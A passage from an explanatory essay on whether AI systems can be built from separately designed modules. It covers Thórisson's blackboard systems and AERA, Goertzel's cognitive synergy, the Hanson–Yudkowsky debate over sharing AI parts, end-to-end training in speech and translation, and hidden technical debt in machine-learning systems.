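The whole system grew from over 40 modules to over 60, with more than 100 types of message. This flexibility meant that two modules could request different changes of state at the same moment, and whichever ran first would invalidate the other's request. The group therefore added modules to settle conflicts. They also restricted which modules could connect, because in their experience free connections soon turned a system into "unmanageable spaghetti".

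Honda's humanoid robot ASIMO used the same method to play a memory card game with people. In *Cognitive Map Architecture*, Ng-Thow-Hing, Thórisson and colleagues (2009) gave the robot two boards, one for the state of its surroundings and one for commands. A researcher could connect an existing program within a few days, mostly by adding two function calls to its main loop. The group could also restart a component, or substitute another with the same interface, without affecting the rest, so these were good modules by the replacement test.

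### Thórisson changes his mind

Later that year, in *From Constructionist to Constructivist A.I*, Thórisson (2009) no longer expected the approach to lead to general intelligence, though he still thought it better than ordinary software development. By then his groups had built systems with over 80 modules. Most modules were a few pages of code, but a system often included two or three with thousands of lines.

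One of Thórisson's complaints was that every piece of the ASIMO and radio-host systems was essential: "take any one away and they break". This shows that no other module could take over a missing module's job, which matters for a robot that has to cope with failures. It does not show that the interfaces were bad, because a part can be essential and still easy to replace, like a car's engine. Thórisson himself describes both systems as "highly modular".

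His complaint about message formats is more serious. The boards could redirect any message to any module while the system was running, so in principle the system could have rearranged itself as it learned. But a module could use only the formats its programmer had planned for. The team also could not alter the many components, such as speech recognisers, that came from outside companies. As a result, the designers' first arrangement was nearly permanent.

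Parnas's rule depends on designers guessing what will last. Thórisson wanted a system that could take on unforeseen tasks, so its designers could not list in advance the messages it would need.

He also objected that the design had no place for some functions that cut across all the modules, which he called transversal. His main examples were attention and learning. Attention here means deciding where the system's computing effort should go. To do that well for 80 modules, a controller would need each one to report what it was working on, how long it would take and how useful the result would be. Each module would also have to respond to the controller's decisions, so adding attention could mean changing every interface in the system. Hearsay-II's scheduler had trouble with a small version of this job.

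An ordinary operating system can share a processor among programs from many companies through a very simple interface because it does not need to estimate whether a program's next result will be worth having. A mind with limited time has to make that estimate constantly, and the value of one module's result depends on what the other modules are doing.

The same difficulty arose with learning. The radio host had a separate learning module, which recorded which actions had worked in which situations. Other modules looked up the best action without any information about how the learning module had found it. The host did learn to adjust its timing to different speakers, but it could learn only about choices that the designers had connected to the learning module. For instance, it could not learn a better way for the speech recogniser to tell two names apart.

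Thórisson's general diagnosis is that the mind is what his *Modeling Multimodal Communication as a Complex System* calls a "heterogeneous, large, densely-coupled system". Heterogeneous means that the parts work in different ways, so understanding one is little help with the next. Densely coupled means that the parts have many connections among them. Such a system is the opposite of Simon's nearly decomposable one. Thórisson distinguishes the number of connections from their tightness, which is how rigid each one is. Message boards make connections looser but don't reduce their number, so a module that depends on 30 others still depends on all of them.

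The evidence for this diagnosis is limited. Thórisson discusses two systems, both his own, and concedes that critics may find them unrepresentative. He calls the claim that general intelligence is too complex for hand design an "operating assumption". Still, he had strong reasons to want the method to work. In *Kristinn Thórisson on constructivist AI*, a 2014 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies risks from advanced AI, he recalls trying to extend the method to attention, reasoning and learning. He found no way to do so, however he redesigned it. Brooks had argued that researchers did not know the right pieces of intelligence, and Thórisson's experience suggests that some of the most important functions may not be separate pieces.

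### Systems that build themselves

Thórisson's remedy was for people to write a small "seed" of goals and basic knowledge, and for the system to write and reorganise the rest of its code as it gained experience. Its components would have to be tiny, because a program cannot reorganise parts it cannot analyse. He proposed hundreds of thousands of them, each about the size of a short function. Loki, a system with components this small, had already performed in live theatre in Paris in 2005.

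The main attempt to carry out the idea is AERA, short for "auto-catalytic, endogenous, reflective architecture". Nivel, Thórisson and colleagues explain in *Autonomous Acquisition of Natural Language* that AERA has no separate components for learning, attention or planning. Its knowledge consists of small programs called models, which make predictions and propose goals. One model might predict that an object will move with the hand holding it. AERA creates new models when a prediction fails or when it reaches a goal unexpectedly, and it discards models that perform badly. A scheduler runs the most valuable jobs first. It calculates their value from the system's current goals and predictions, so attention improves as the models improve.

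The group tested an AERA agent called S1 by having it watch two people in a mock television interview. In the first experiment, one person asked the other to move coloured cubes and spheres around a table. After watching for about two and a half minutes, S1 could play either role, and it made no mistakes in ten minutes of interaction. S1 had learned that the word "it" meant whichever object its most valuable goals concerned, a modest example of attention and language working together.

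The second experiment used a vocabulary of 100 words and longer sentences about recycling. S1 watched for about 20 hours and then took either role without errors, in sessions that the group recorded for about 15 minutes. The group gave it no grammar, but its seed contained basic movements, categories of sensory data and a few goals, such as getting the interviewer to say "thank you" or ask another question. Speech recognition was still done by a separate component, which made so many errors that the group restricted its output to the 100 words.

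This was a real result, but only for one kind of conversation. In 2014 AERA could learn only from surprises in what it observed, so it had difficulty with hidden causes. OpenAERA, the current project site, describes a version that also learns about causes by experimenting. The group acknowledges in OpenAERA's *Frequently Asked Questions* that it has "only partially solved" many of the problems of coordinating so many small processes, and OpenAERA's *Welcome to AERA* says the system is still under development. Thórisson and Minsky (2022) again called for a shared methodology and a stronger theory of intelligence in *The Future of AI Research*.

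AERA's design also loses much of the expected benefit of modules. The finished system has hundreds of small parts or more, but it writes most of them itself and may replace them at any time. It has no attention module, for example, that a second laboratory could agree to supply.

### Cognitive synergy

Ben Goertzel, who leads the OpenCog project, continued to design separate components by hand. He thought the components would have to help each other while they worked, which he called cognitive synergy. *Toward a Formal Model of Cognitive Synergy* (Goertzel, 2017) assumes that a general intelligence needs several kinds of memory, such as memory for facts, skills and events, each with its own process for creating knowledge. Each process will sometimes get stuck because it has too many possibilities to search, and the others should then be able to help it continue.

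Suppose an AI system is using a reasoning process to work out why a door will not open, and there are thousands of possible next steps. A second process that looks for patterns in past events might find that the door usually sticks after rain, which leaves only a few steps worth trying. Goertzel uses category theory, a branch of mathematics, to express this as an inequality. Roughly, two processes have synergy when translating a problem from one process's terms into the other's, working on it there and translating the result back takes less effort than continuing with the first process alone.

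This requires much more from an interface than passing on finished answers does. Each process must be able to hand over a partly solved problem in a form that another can use, so it has to expose some of the internal workings that Parnas would have hidden. OpenCog's processes do this through a large shared network of facts, concepts and procedures.

In *Why is evaluating partial progress toward human-level AGI so hard?* (2011), Goertzel and his colleague Jared Wigmore used synergy to explain why researchers found it so hard to measure progress towards human-level AI. They imagined a system that needs ten components to reach human level. With eight it is badly impaired, and with six or seven it can hardly do anything. They said the real situation is surely less strict, and that other designs might need a different number of components.

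Goertzel and Wigmore then propose a stronger hypothesis, "tricky cognitive synergy", which says that for any task, someone can build a system that is simpler than any six of the ten components and does the task better than those six would. A component that has to cooperate with many others needs extra flexibility, which makes it harder to build and may not help on a single task. They report that this matched their experience with OpenCog, where fitting a process into the whole system tended to take more work than preparing a similar one to run alone. If they are right, specialised programs will beat an unfinished general system on every test until it is nearly complete.

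A simple calculation shows what this would mean for a team working on one component. It is an illustration and does not come from Goertzel and Wigmore. Give each of ten parts a quality between 0 and 1, and let the ability of the whole be the product:

$$A = q_1 \times q_2 \times \cdots \times q_{10}$$

Now suppose one team perfects its part, raising its quality from 0.5 to 1.

| Quality of the other nine parts | Ability before | Ability after | Gain |
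|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.00098 | 0.00195 | 0.001 |
| 0.7 | 0.020 | 0.040 | 0.020 |
| 0.9 | 0.194 | 0.387 | 0.19 |

The team does the same work in each case, but the gain is about 200 times as large in the last row as in the first. If ability is the share of questions answered correctly, the system in the first row would go from about one correct answer to about two on a test of 1,000 questions. Chance alone could easily produce that difference, so the team, like Simon's burglar with a safe whose dials do not click, cannot tell from the whole system whether its part has improved.

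The formula optimistically assumes that a better part always improves the whole. With real coupling, a change that improves a part on its own test might make it fit the others less well. Then the team would not know which changes to make even if it could measure the whole system perfectly.

Clinicians face a related problem when they assess brain injuries. Tom Michael, who works in neuropsychological assessment, commented under the post that tests can reliably show that a patient has trouble planning, but that planning depends on several processes working together, so it is very hard to tell which of them the injury has damaged.

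### Objections to the synergy argument

Goertzel and Wigmore expected readers to see their argument as an excuse for having little to show. They replied that they would celebrate any convincing way to measure partial progress, and admitted that their argument was qualitative and proved nothing. By their account, a project would have few impressive results until late whether or not it was on the right path, so researchers could never tell from a lack of results that their design was bad. Goertzel and Wigmore also suggested that the difficulty of measuring partial progress comes from the nature of general intelligence and not from "the primitive state of the AGI [artificial general intelligence] field". If so, the field could mature without making partial systems any easier to judge.

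*Mapping the Landscape of Human-Level Artificial General Intelligence* (Adams, Arel and colleagues, 2012) repeats a warning by the researchers John Laird and Robert Wray that a design may meet some of the requirements for general intelligence and still be impossible to extend to the rest. The roadmap, which had twelve contributors including Goertzel, also reports that the field had nearly as many designs as researchers, and names the lack of a common framework for collaboration as the greatest obstacle to progress.

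Later events count against the claim that an unfinished system will show little. A reader of the 2011 post, Josh Jordan, suggested measuring progress with the Hutter Prize, a contest for compressing text. Goertzel answered that small gains would come from adjusting existing methods, dramatic gains would be extremely hard, and there might be no feasible progress in between. Compressing text well is mathematically the same problem as predicting what comes next in it, and modern language models learn by predicting text. Over the next 15 years, they improved at this in many measurable steps and became useful for more and more tasks as they improved.

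*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026) notes that many current systems learn only during training or from the material in front of them, and argues that a robust system should keep acquiring and retaining new skills. Systems can evidently do a great deal while lacking much of this important ability, which is strong evidence against the strict ten-component picture. It is weaker evidence about separately built components, because the makers of language models trained most of the system together and did not have to detect the effect of one team's module.

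Burnell and colleagues at Google DeepMind designed their framework to measure partial progress. It divides cognition into ten faculties. Eight are basic: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (monitoring one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, combine several of these.

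Testers would give a system many unpublished tasks for each faculty, and give the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education. They would then report the percentage of people the system beats on each faculty. A system might beat 90% of people at reasoning and 20% at learning, for example. This avoids the difficulty in the calculation, since a gain in one faculty is visible even when the others are poor. Burnell and colleagues expect a serious weakness to cause failures on some real tasks but not all, though they say researchers still need to establish how each faculty affects practical work.

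Many of the tests do not exist yet. In *Measuring progress toward AGI*, Burnell and Kelly (2026) announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for tests of the five faculties with the largest gaps. These include attention and learning, the functions that Thórisson could not find a place for among his modules.

The faculties are also not modules. The framework deliberately excludes how a system produces its results, and Burnell and colleagues recommend testing the system as a whole, with its built-in tools, partly because its components may not be easy to separate. A laboratory could learn from a low attention score that its system is easily distracted, but not which part to change or whether a single team could fix the problem.

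## The 2008 debate on whether AI projects can share parts

In late 2008, Robin Hanson and Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about whether general AI projects would keep using so many different designs. Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, expected designs to converge until rival projects could trade improvements. Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at what is now MIRI, expected each project to remain largely closed to the others.

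*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts by Hanson and Yudkowsky. Most of the posts address the larger question of whether a single AI system could improve itself so fast that it overtook the rest of the world within weeks. Sharing parts mattered to that question because a system can't easily pull ahead if its rivals can buy or copy its improvements.

### Cyc as a shared store of knowledge

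Hanson's main example was Cyc, a project that Douglas Lenat started in 1984. Its staff wrote down everyday facts and rules by hand in a formal logic, and a program drew conclusions from them. Given that Bob is in Paris and that nobody can be in two cities at once, such a program can conclude that Bob is not in London.

Lenat had earlier written Eurisko, a program that could improve some of its own methods. In "I Heart Cyc", Hanson says Lenat learned from it that programs learn slowly mainly because they know so little, so people have to enter knowledge by hand until a system has enough to read and ask questions for itself. Lenat and his colleague R. V. Guha wanted the result to be "a shared information resource" for many programs. Cyc would then be a general-knowledge module that one project could build and others could connect to. This was an ambitious choice because general knowledge, like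 household consumption in Simon's economy, may be the hardest part to separate from the rest of a mind.

Hanson thought that a mind's ability comes mostly from its accumulated content and less from its architecture, the overall design that holds the content. He cited Douglas Engelbart's team, which demonstrated the computer mouse, hypertext and video conferencing in 1968, years ahead of almost everyone else. Yet these inventions did not make the team extraordinarily productive, and it broke up after losing most of its funding in the early 1970s. Hanson argued that a useful tool needs thousands of small insights as well as a few large ones, and that these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

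If AI projects can share parts, a project that starts from scratch is at a great disadvantage. Hanson thought that AI researchers started from scratch anyway because they cared more about writing papers than about making real systems. He expected this to change. In "Shared AI Wins" he argues that almost every technology begins in many incompatible forms, as cars did when some ran on steam, and then settles on a few standards. Competitors then make small changes to the accepted design, so each group can use the others' improvements. This is an early version of the maturity claim, the idea that AI is hard to divide into modules because the field is young, and that this will get easier as the field matures.

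One of Hanson's later posts makes the argument harder to sustain. In 2010 he compared minds to cities, whose parts depend on each other so intricately that nobody can successfully redesign the whole at once. He meant this as a reason to doubt sudden breakthroughs, but the same interdependence would make it hard to move a part from one mind to another, just as London's underground would not fit beneath New York. Hanson's position therefore relies heavily on standards, because two systems can exchange parts if both have developed around the same conventions.

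### Yudkowsky's apple

Yudkowsky replied that AI researchers could already get raw data, such as records of chess games, but nobody sold what a program had worked out from the data. In "Permitted Possibilities and Locality" he imagines two AI systems that each encounter an apple for the first time. Each forms its own concept of the apple and builds further ideas on it. Their thoughts are then "effectively written in a different language", even if the systems run identical code.

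Suppose, for example, that two networks with the same design each describe a fruit by two numbers. During training, the first network learns to use its first number for redness and its second for size, while the second network learns the reverse. A small red apple is then (9, 2) in the first network and (2, 9) in the second. If an engineer copied (9, 2) from the first network to the second, the second would treat the apple as a large fruit with hardly any red.

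Different architectures would make the problem worse. Yudkowsky concluded that most programmers would find it easier to have their own system relearn everything from a standard set of examples, especially as computing became cheaper. Improvements in code would also be hard to share, because a better way of storing memories is of little use to a system that stores them differently. He expected sharing to become harder as systems became more sophisticated, and easier again only much later.

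He allowed some exceptions. Systems built by the same programmers could exchange what they had learned if designed to do so, and very advanced systems might be able to translate what others had learned. Projects could also share general algorithms, although he noted that only a few had ever become widely used.

Yudkowsky described the brain as a set of specialised parts that pass information to one another, like the production lines of an economy. He thought that any one human ability depends on most of these parts. He doubted that anyone could build an AI system that did biology research at a human level and nothing else, just as no economy can make toasters but not light bulbs. He also thought that a separate project could not supply one of a mind's parts.

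### Does Cyc's knowledge mean anything?

Yudkowsky thought that Cyc contained hardly any real knowledge. His reply to "I Heart Cyc" proposes replacing every English name in a program with a random string, then seeing what the program can still do. The chess computer Deep Blue would play as well as before. In Cyc, "Paris is the capital of France" would become something like "G42 has relation G17 to G9", and Yudkowsky expected that Cyc could then do little beyond some counting and logic. Although Cyc's interface specified the form of each statement, the people reading the statements supplied most of the meaning.

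Hanson answered that scrambling every word a person hears or speaks would also destroy that person's ability to converse. It would, but the person could still recognise Paris from a photograph. A better defence is that a large enough web of statements might have only one sensible interpretation, as a long coded message usually does. But finding it could take an enormous amount of computing, and the only reason for another project to borrow Cyc's knowledge is to save work.

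Cyc also had to treat each of its statements as true only in certain contexts, which it distinguished by their assumptions. This was because everyday assertions hold only by default, and some are plainly wrong in settings such as heart surgery (Lenat 1995). A project that copied the statements would have to copy this system of contexts too.

The dispute over Cyc reflected a disagreement about how much of intelligence anyone can summarise. In "Artificial Mysterious Intelligence", Yudkowsky compared AI researchers to alchemists, who memorised countless facts about acids because they did not know about atoms and molecules. The work became much easier once chemists understood these. He saw piling up common-sense facts as one of several ways to avoid understanding intelligence. Hanson replied that some systems are "a mass of details", and that the record of powerful insights in AI was not encouraging.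 He later added that the obvious flaws in human thinking show that better designs are possible, but do not show how much of a mind's ability comes from its design.

### Where they actually disagreed

Yudkowsky and Hanson agreed that AI projects in 2008 shared little and that a mind needs a great deal of knowledge. Their views on how it gets that knowledge were fairly close. Yudkowsky asked whether a growing baby receives raw data or data that its parents have already processed. Hanson said it gets both, along with inborn tendencies to notice some patterns and ignore others, which he also counted as content. Yudkowsky thought an AI system would be similar, but with less built in at the start.

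Hanson and Yudkowsky disagreed about what would happen if AI designs became alike. Hanson thought incompatible designs were the main obstacle to sharing, so common standards would largely remove it. Yudkowsky thought learning itself creates incompatibility, so two systems with the same design would still be unable to use each other's learned contents directly. Designs did become alike in the following years, which provided a good test of the disagreement.

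### What became of Cyc

Hanson had said that if knowledge mattered as much as Lenat believed, serious AI projects should import Cyc's and translate it into their own formats. No major project built its system this way. In 1995, Lenat had written that he had "very high" hopes for language understanding and machine learning over the next ten years. MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* (2016) described a system based on Cyc that helped the Cleveland Clinic find patients for medical studies. Doctors could type a question in ordinary English and get the reasoning behind each match. But the developers first had to add medical knowledge and a new interface, so the system was closer to a custom product than to a part that anyone could plug in. Stephen Wolfram, a computer scientist who admired the project, recalls in *Remembering Doug Lenat (1950–2023)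 and His Quest to Capture the World* (2023) that he never managed to use Cyc himself.

Hanson also predicted that AI systems that could use Cyc would be feasible well before systems that could use ordinary human writing. In a comment on Jotto999's post *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* (2022), Zack M. Davis points out that large language models seem to have clearly falsified this. They learn from books and web pages that nobody has translated into logic. Davis thinks they also count against Hanson's view that nobody could reach human-level intelligence by feeding raw data into the right mathematical design.

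That second point is weaker. Books and web pages are "raw" only in the sense that nobody prepared them for a machine. They are also the largest available record of what people have learned, and Hanson had told Yudkowsky that an AI system would need to inherit big chunks of such a record. So Hanson seems to have been right that content matters but wrong about its form. By 2011 he had acknowledged that Lenat might have chosen the wrong content or format.

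### After the designs converged

People looking back at the debate still award the point about sharing to opposite sides, mostly because they count different things as sharing.

Hanson's prediction about designs held up very well. Nearly all leading language models now use variants of the transformer, a kind of neural network that Google researchers introduced in 2017. (In a 2008 post, Yudkowsky recalls answering "emphatically not" when asked if he was using neural networks.) A better way to train transformers can help with speech and images as well as text, and researchers who publish their code save others from writing it again. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who also commented on the 2022 post, observed that many laboratories had about equally good approaches and that none had improved much on the basic formula. According to the Stanford Emerging Technology Review (2026), traditional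 machine learning needed entirely new models for sufficiently different problems, whereas people can use a foundation model for many problems.

Engineers also reuse trained parts. An encoder is a network that turns text or images into lists of numbers, like the photograph network in the captioning example. Since the late 2010s, engineers have routinely taken a published encoder, such as Google's BERT for text, and trained a small program on top of it for their own task. They can also attach an image encoder to a language model by training a connecting layer on captioned pictures.

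Yudkowsky's apple example helps explain why this works. He had suggested that two systems could identify a concept they shared by looking at the same apple, and so begin to build a common language. Similarly, anyone who showed the two fruit networks a dozen fruits could work out that the numbers need swapping. Real networks use thousands of numbers and usually spread each property over many of them, so the connecting layer has to learn the translation. Captioned pictures give it millions of examples to learn from, each serving the same purpose as the apple. Yudkowsky described roughly the right mechanism but expected it to take far more work.

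He was more accurate about moving knowledge directly between finished models. Nobody has a routine way to transfer what one language model has learned about chemistry directly into a model with a different design. Averaging the parameters of two networks works mainly when both began as copies of the same trained network, a case similar to the exception he made for systems built by the same programmers. When a laboratory makes a large change to a model's design, it usually trains the new model from scratch.

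Some of this may reflect a lack of demand, since large language models learn from much the same text and transferring one's contents to another may add little. But that does not explain why a laboratory retrains its own models when reusing the old parameters would save it a great deal of money. Incompatible contents are probably part of the reason.

A model's outputs are easier to share. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek used worked solutions from its R1 model to train smaller models that Alibaba and Meta had released. Ordinary written language was good enough for this, though Yudkowsky had thought that even identical systems would need a special language for exchanging knowledge. The smaller models still needed further training to learn from the solutions, as he would have expected.

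| What projects share | Practice in 2025 and 2026 | Whose view fits better |
|---|---|---|
| Methods | Useful to most projects, because designs are similar | Hanson |
| Code | Widely reused when its owners release it | Hanson |
| Data | Widely reused, but each new model learns from it again | Both |
| Outputs | One model's text can train a model of another design | Mostly Hanson |
| Parameters | People copy whole models and encoders, but seldom move their contents into a different design | Mostly Yudkowsky |

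Only the last row involves trained parts, and even there people mostly copy a whole network and fit something new to it. The field settled on a standard network design, but not on a standard way to divide an AI system into parts that different suppliers could build. The standards Hanson expected did arrive, but they made it easier for each laboratory to build its own whole system. Daniel Kokotajlo, another commenter on the 2022 post, thought it increasingly unlikely that general AI would be assembled, like a fighter jet, from specialised modules made by different subcontractors. Christiano likewise judged that Yudkowsky had predicted unusually well whether progress would come from general methods or from separate engineering for each field.

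## 2012 to 2019: training across the boundaries between parts

In 2012 a neural network called AlexNet won a leading image-recognition contest by a wide margin. Most earlier entrants had designed one program by hand to pick out edges and textures, then trained another to name the object. AlexNet learned both steps together from labelled photographs. Over the next few years, engineers working on speech, translation and other fields also combined many parts that had been built separately and trained them together.

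### Training two parts together

Suppose a system has two parts. The first, *f*, turns an input *x* into an intermediate result, and the second, *g*, turns that result into an answer, so the whole system computes *g*(*f*(*x*)). In a speech system, *x* might be a recording, *f*(*x*) a list of speech sounds, and *g*(*f*(*x*)) a sentence.

One way to train this system is to give *f* a target of its own. People label recordings with the correct sounds *z*, and one team adjusts *f* until it makes as few mistakes on them as possible. Another team then adjusts *g* to turn the output of *f* into the correct sentence *y*. If ℓ measures errors in the sounds and *L* measures errors in the sentence, the teams solve two problems in order:

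$$\hat f = \arg\min_f \; \mathbb{E}\,[\ell(f(x), z)], \qquad \hat g = \arg\min_g \; \mathbb{E}\,[L(g(\hat f(x)), y)].$$

End-to-end training does without the labels *z* and adjusts both parts to reduce the final error:

$$\min_{f,\,g} \; \mathbb{E}\,[L(g(f(x)), y)].$$

The best result of the joint search can't be worse than the result of separate training, because the joint search could choose the separately trained pair. It is often better, because some mistakes about sounds matter more than others. For example, one version of *f* might get 8% of sounds wrong, including many that distinguish "fifteen" from "fifty", while another gets 10% wrong, but only where the rest of the sentence makes the word obvious. The second version would produce better sentences even though it gets more sounds wrong.

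The training method, backpropagation, works out how a small change in each adjustable number would affect the final error, then moves each number slightly in the direction that helps. For a number θ inside *f*, the calculation is a product:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta} = \frac{\partial L}{\partial g}\cdot\frac{\partial g}{\partial f}\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial \theta}.$$

The middle factor depends on the current state of *g*, so every correction to *f* suits that particular *g*. The two parts therefore become coupled as they learn.

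As with the two captioning networks trained together, the drawback is that nobody has decided what the numbers passing from *f* to *g* mean. So nobody can write a specification for *f* or test it without *g*, and no team can take full responsibility for it.

The argument for joint training also assumes that the search finds the best pair, which it may not. *Limits of End-to-End Learning* (2017) reports networks in which joint training fails so badly that no module learns anything, although each can learn if the others are already trained and frozen. The paper describes its problems as somewhat contrived.

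Rare failures are a more practical concern. To show that an end-to-end system fails less than once in a billion cases, engineers need roughly a billion examples. *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training* (2016) points out that if three separate modules each fail about once in a million cases, multiplying the rates, with a small correction, gives a bound of about one in a billion billion on their combined failure rate. But the multiplication works only if the modules seldom fail on the same cases, which is hard to guarantee when one module's output is another's input.

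### Speech and translation

In speech recognition, Harpy's merged network had beaten Hearsay-II's modules in 1976, but people had written Harpy's knowledge by hand. By 2015 a typical speech system was a pipeline with separate components for extracting features from the sound, recognising speech sounds, storing pronunciations, adapting to the speaker and estimating which words were likely to follow each other. Amodei, Anubhai and colleagues at the Chinese company Baidu replaced most of these components with a single network in *Deep Speech 2* (2015).

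The network's input is a spectrogram, which records how much energy the sound has at each frequency over time. The best English version has 11 layers and about 100 million adjustable numbers. For each short slice of sound, it gives a probability to every letter or pair of letters, and to a blank. A transcript of the word "cat" does not show when the speaker reached the "a". The training method therefore adds up the probabilities of all the ways to spread the letters over the slices, and adjusts the network to raise the total. Some earlier networks needed another speech system to supply the timing.

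Baidu trained the English network on 11,940 hours of speech and compared it with paid human transcribers. The figures are percentages of words wrong.

| Test | Deep Speech 2 | People |
|---|---|---|
| News articles read aloud (1992 test) | 3.60 | 5.03 |
| Audiobooks, clear recordings | 5.33 | 5.83 |
| Indian accents | 22.44 | 22.15 |
| Real background noise | 21.79 | 11.84 |

Almost the same design worked for Mandarin once the group changed the output from letters to about 6,000 characters. It didn't need the pronunciation component or the special treatment of tones that older Mandarin systems often needed. On 100 short voice queries, it got 3.7% of characters wrong, while five people working together got 4.0% wrong.

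These comparisons do not isolate the effect of joint training, because the group also used far more data than most researchers had. The error rate on one development test fell from 29% with 120 hours of English training data to 8.5% with 12,000 hours. Joint training let the group use the extra data without asking specialists to revise each component.

One separate module survived. Transcribed speech is scarce and ordinary text is plentiful, so Amodei and colleagues trained a language model on 250 million lines of text to estimate how likely a sentence is. The system chooses the transcript *y* with the highest value of

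$$Q(y) = \log p_{\text{speech}}(y \mid x) + \alpha \log p_{\text{text}}(y) + \beta \times (\text{number of words in } y).$$

Both parts output probabilities, so the interface between them is fairly clean, although the group still had to tune the weights α and β to combine them. In one network, adding the language model reduced the error rate from 14.9% to 9.5%. The language model removed 48% of a shallow network's errors but only 36% of a deeper one's. Amodei and colleagues suspect that the deeper network had learned more about language from the speech data, and so overlapped more with the language model.

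Machine translation changed in a similar way. Google's earlier system translated words and short phrases and then assembled the results. In 2016 Google replaced it with a system of three networks. An encoder processed the original sentence, a decoder wrote the translation piece by piece, and an attention network calculated how much weight to give each part of the original at each step. Although the networks had distinct roles, Google trained them together on sentences paired with their translations.

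Wu, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Neural Machine Translation System*, report about 60% fewer errors than the old system, meaning that the new system closed about 60% of the gap between the old one and human translators. People rated translations of 500 sentences in each language pair from 0 to 6. From English to French, the old system averaged 4.93, the new one 5.30 and human translators 5.50, so the new system closed 64% of the gap. Earlier end-to-end systems had usually been less accurate than phrase-based ones, especially with very large amounts of data. The theoretical advantage of joint training took years of work to achieve.

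Someone still has to choose the final error, and may choose poorly. The Google group tried training directly on BLEU, a standard score that counts the short word sequences a translation shares with a human one. BLEU rose from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. The group thought the test might have been too small to detect an improvement, or that BLEU might not reflect what people value. They left BLEU training out of the experiments on Google's own translation data.

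### "Changing Anything Changes Everything"

Most companies could not turn a whole product into one network. An online service might use hundreds of models that different teams had trained at different times. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*, by Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015), describes maintaining such systems at Google. Technical debt is the extra work that programmers face later because they built something quickly. The paper draws on practical experience and contains no measurements, but it clearly explains why boundaries between learned components tend to fail.

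One problem it describes arises when someone corrects an input that was always slightly wrong. Suppose one team's model estimates a room's temperature and reads 2 degrees high. Another team trains a heating model on these estimates and on records of how warm people felt, and the heating model learns to subtract 2. When the first team corrects its mistake, the heating model still subtracts 2, so it now treats the room as 2 degrees colder than it is.

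| | Actual temperature | Sensor model's estimate | Value the heating model acts on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 20 | 22 | 20 |
| After the correction | 20 | 20 | 18 |
| After retraining the heating model | 20 | 20 | 20 |

In the first team's tests, the error falls from 2 degrees to 0, but the error of the whole system rises from 0 to 2, so the heating comes on in a room that is already warm enough. If a programmer had written "subtract 2", someone could find the line and delete it, but a learned correction may be spread over thousands of numbers, and the heating team may not know it exists.

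Retraining solves this problem, provided the heating team hears about the change. Sculley and colleagues suggest keeping a frozen copy of the old estimates until their users have tested the new ones. But the frozen copy can become out of date, and someone has to maintain both versions.

The more general problem is entanglement. A learned model mixes its inputs, so the best use of each depends on all the others. Suppose a model averages the readings of two thermometers whose errors are independent and equally large. The most accurate average gives each a weight of 50%. If engineers replace the first thermometer with one whose typical error is half as large, the best weights become 80% and 20%. The second thermometer hasn't changed, but the model should now rely on it much less. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". It also applies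 to adding or removing an input, selecting different training data, or changing a setting such as when training stops.

Engineers can make the coupling worse by taking shortcuts. If a company has a model that predicts which adverts people will click in Britain and wants one for Ireland, the quickest solution is to train a small model that corrects the British predictions. Another team may later build a correction for Northern Ireland on top of the Irish one, creating a "correction cascade". Improving the British model then disrupts both corrections, and eventually improving any single model can make the whole system worse. Sculley and colleagues recommend giving the original model enough information to tell the cases apart, or building a separate model.

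Other teams may also use a model's predictions without telling its owners, perhaps by reading them from a log file. The paper calls these teams' systems undeclared consumers. The compiler team relied on Johan's napkin in a similar way, but Johan had met that team. A model's owners cannot warn teams they don't know about, so even an improvement to the model may break another system. Access controls help because they force users to identify themselves.

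Better discipline would prevent many of these failures, but Sculley and colleagues explain why it cannot restore strict boundaries. Programmers use machine learning when they can't state the desired behaviour in ordinary code without relying on data. For example, it is easy to write a specification for sorting numbers, but nobody can write a complete one for which photographs contain a mouse. The training data are therefore part of a learned component's specification, and the component changes when the data change.

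In *Two big challenges in machine learning* (2015), Léon Bottou, a researcher at Facebook, described the same difficulty from the user's side. He compared a sorting program, which still sorts when a programmer uses it for an unusual new purpose, with a program that recognises objects. The object recogniser might come with a promise of less than 1% errors on 1,000 kinds of object, but the promise refers to a particular set of test pictures, and the output may be nonsense for pictures of a different kind. Bottou called this a weak contract and suggested strengthening it by training systems to recognise the cases they can't handle and decline to answer.

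Bottou also showed how two sensible teams can mislead each other without exchanging any data directly. In his example, a red team chooses which items a website recommends. It includes a few random items, because it can learn whether people like an item only by showing it. A blue team chooses fonts, and its model learns to enlarge items that people are likely to click. The random items are less popular, so the model shrinks them, and even fewer people click on them. The red team concludes that there is little left to discover and shows fewer random items.

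Neither team has made a mistake by its own standards. Even if the interface specifies the form of every recommendation perfectly, each team's training data depend on what the other team's model does. Bottou doubted that a manager could prevent such problems by watching the teams more closely, since this becomes impractical when there are many of them.

### When better parts make a worse system

Combining several models to reduce errors can also create coupling. Suppose three models vote on a yes-or-no question about ten photographs. The first is wrong on photographs 1 to 3, the second on 4 to 6, and the third on 7 to 9. At least two models are right every time, so the vote is always correct. If a better model that is wrong only on photographs 4 and 5 replaces the first, two models are wrong on each of those photographs, and the vote is correct on only eight of the ten. Sculley and colleagues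 warned that improving one model can make the combined system less accurate in this way. A team therefore cannot judge a new model by that model's accuracy alone.

In *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016), Nushi, Kamar and colleagues looked for such effects in a real system that captions photographs. It had three separately trained parts. A detector listed words for what it found in the picture, a language model used the words to write 500 possible captions without seeing the picture, and a ranker chose the best one. The researchers paid people online to correct the output of each part, fed the corrections back into the system, and asked other people to judge the resulting captions. This let them measure the effect of improving a part before anyone built the better version.

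| What people corrected | Satisfactory captions |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 57.8% |
| Detected activities only | 57.1% |
| Detected objects only | 69.1% |
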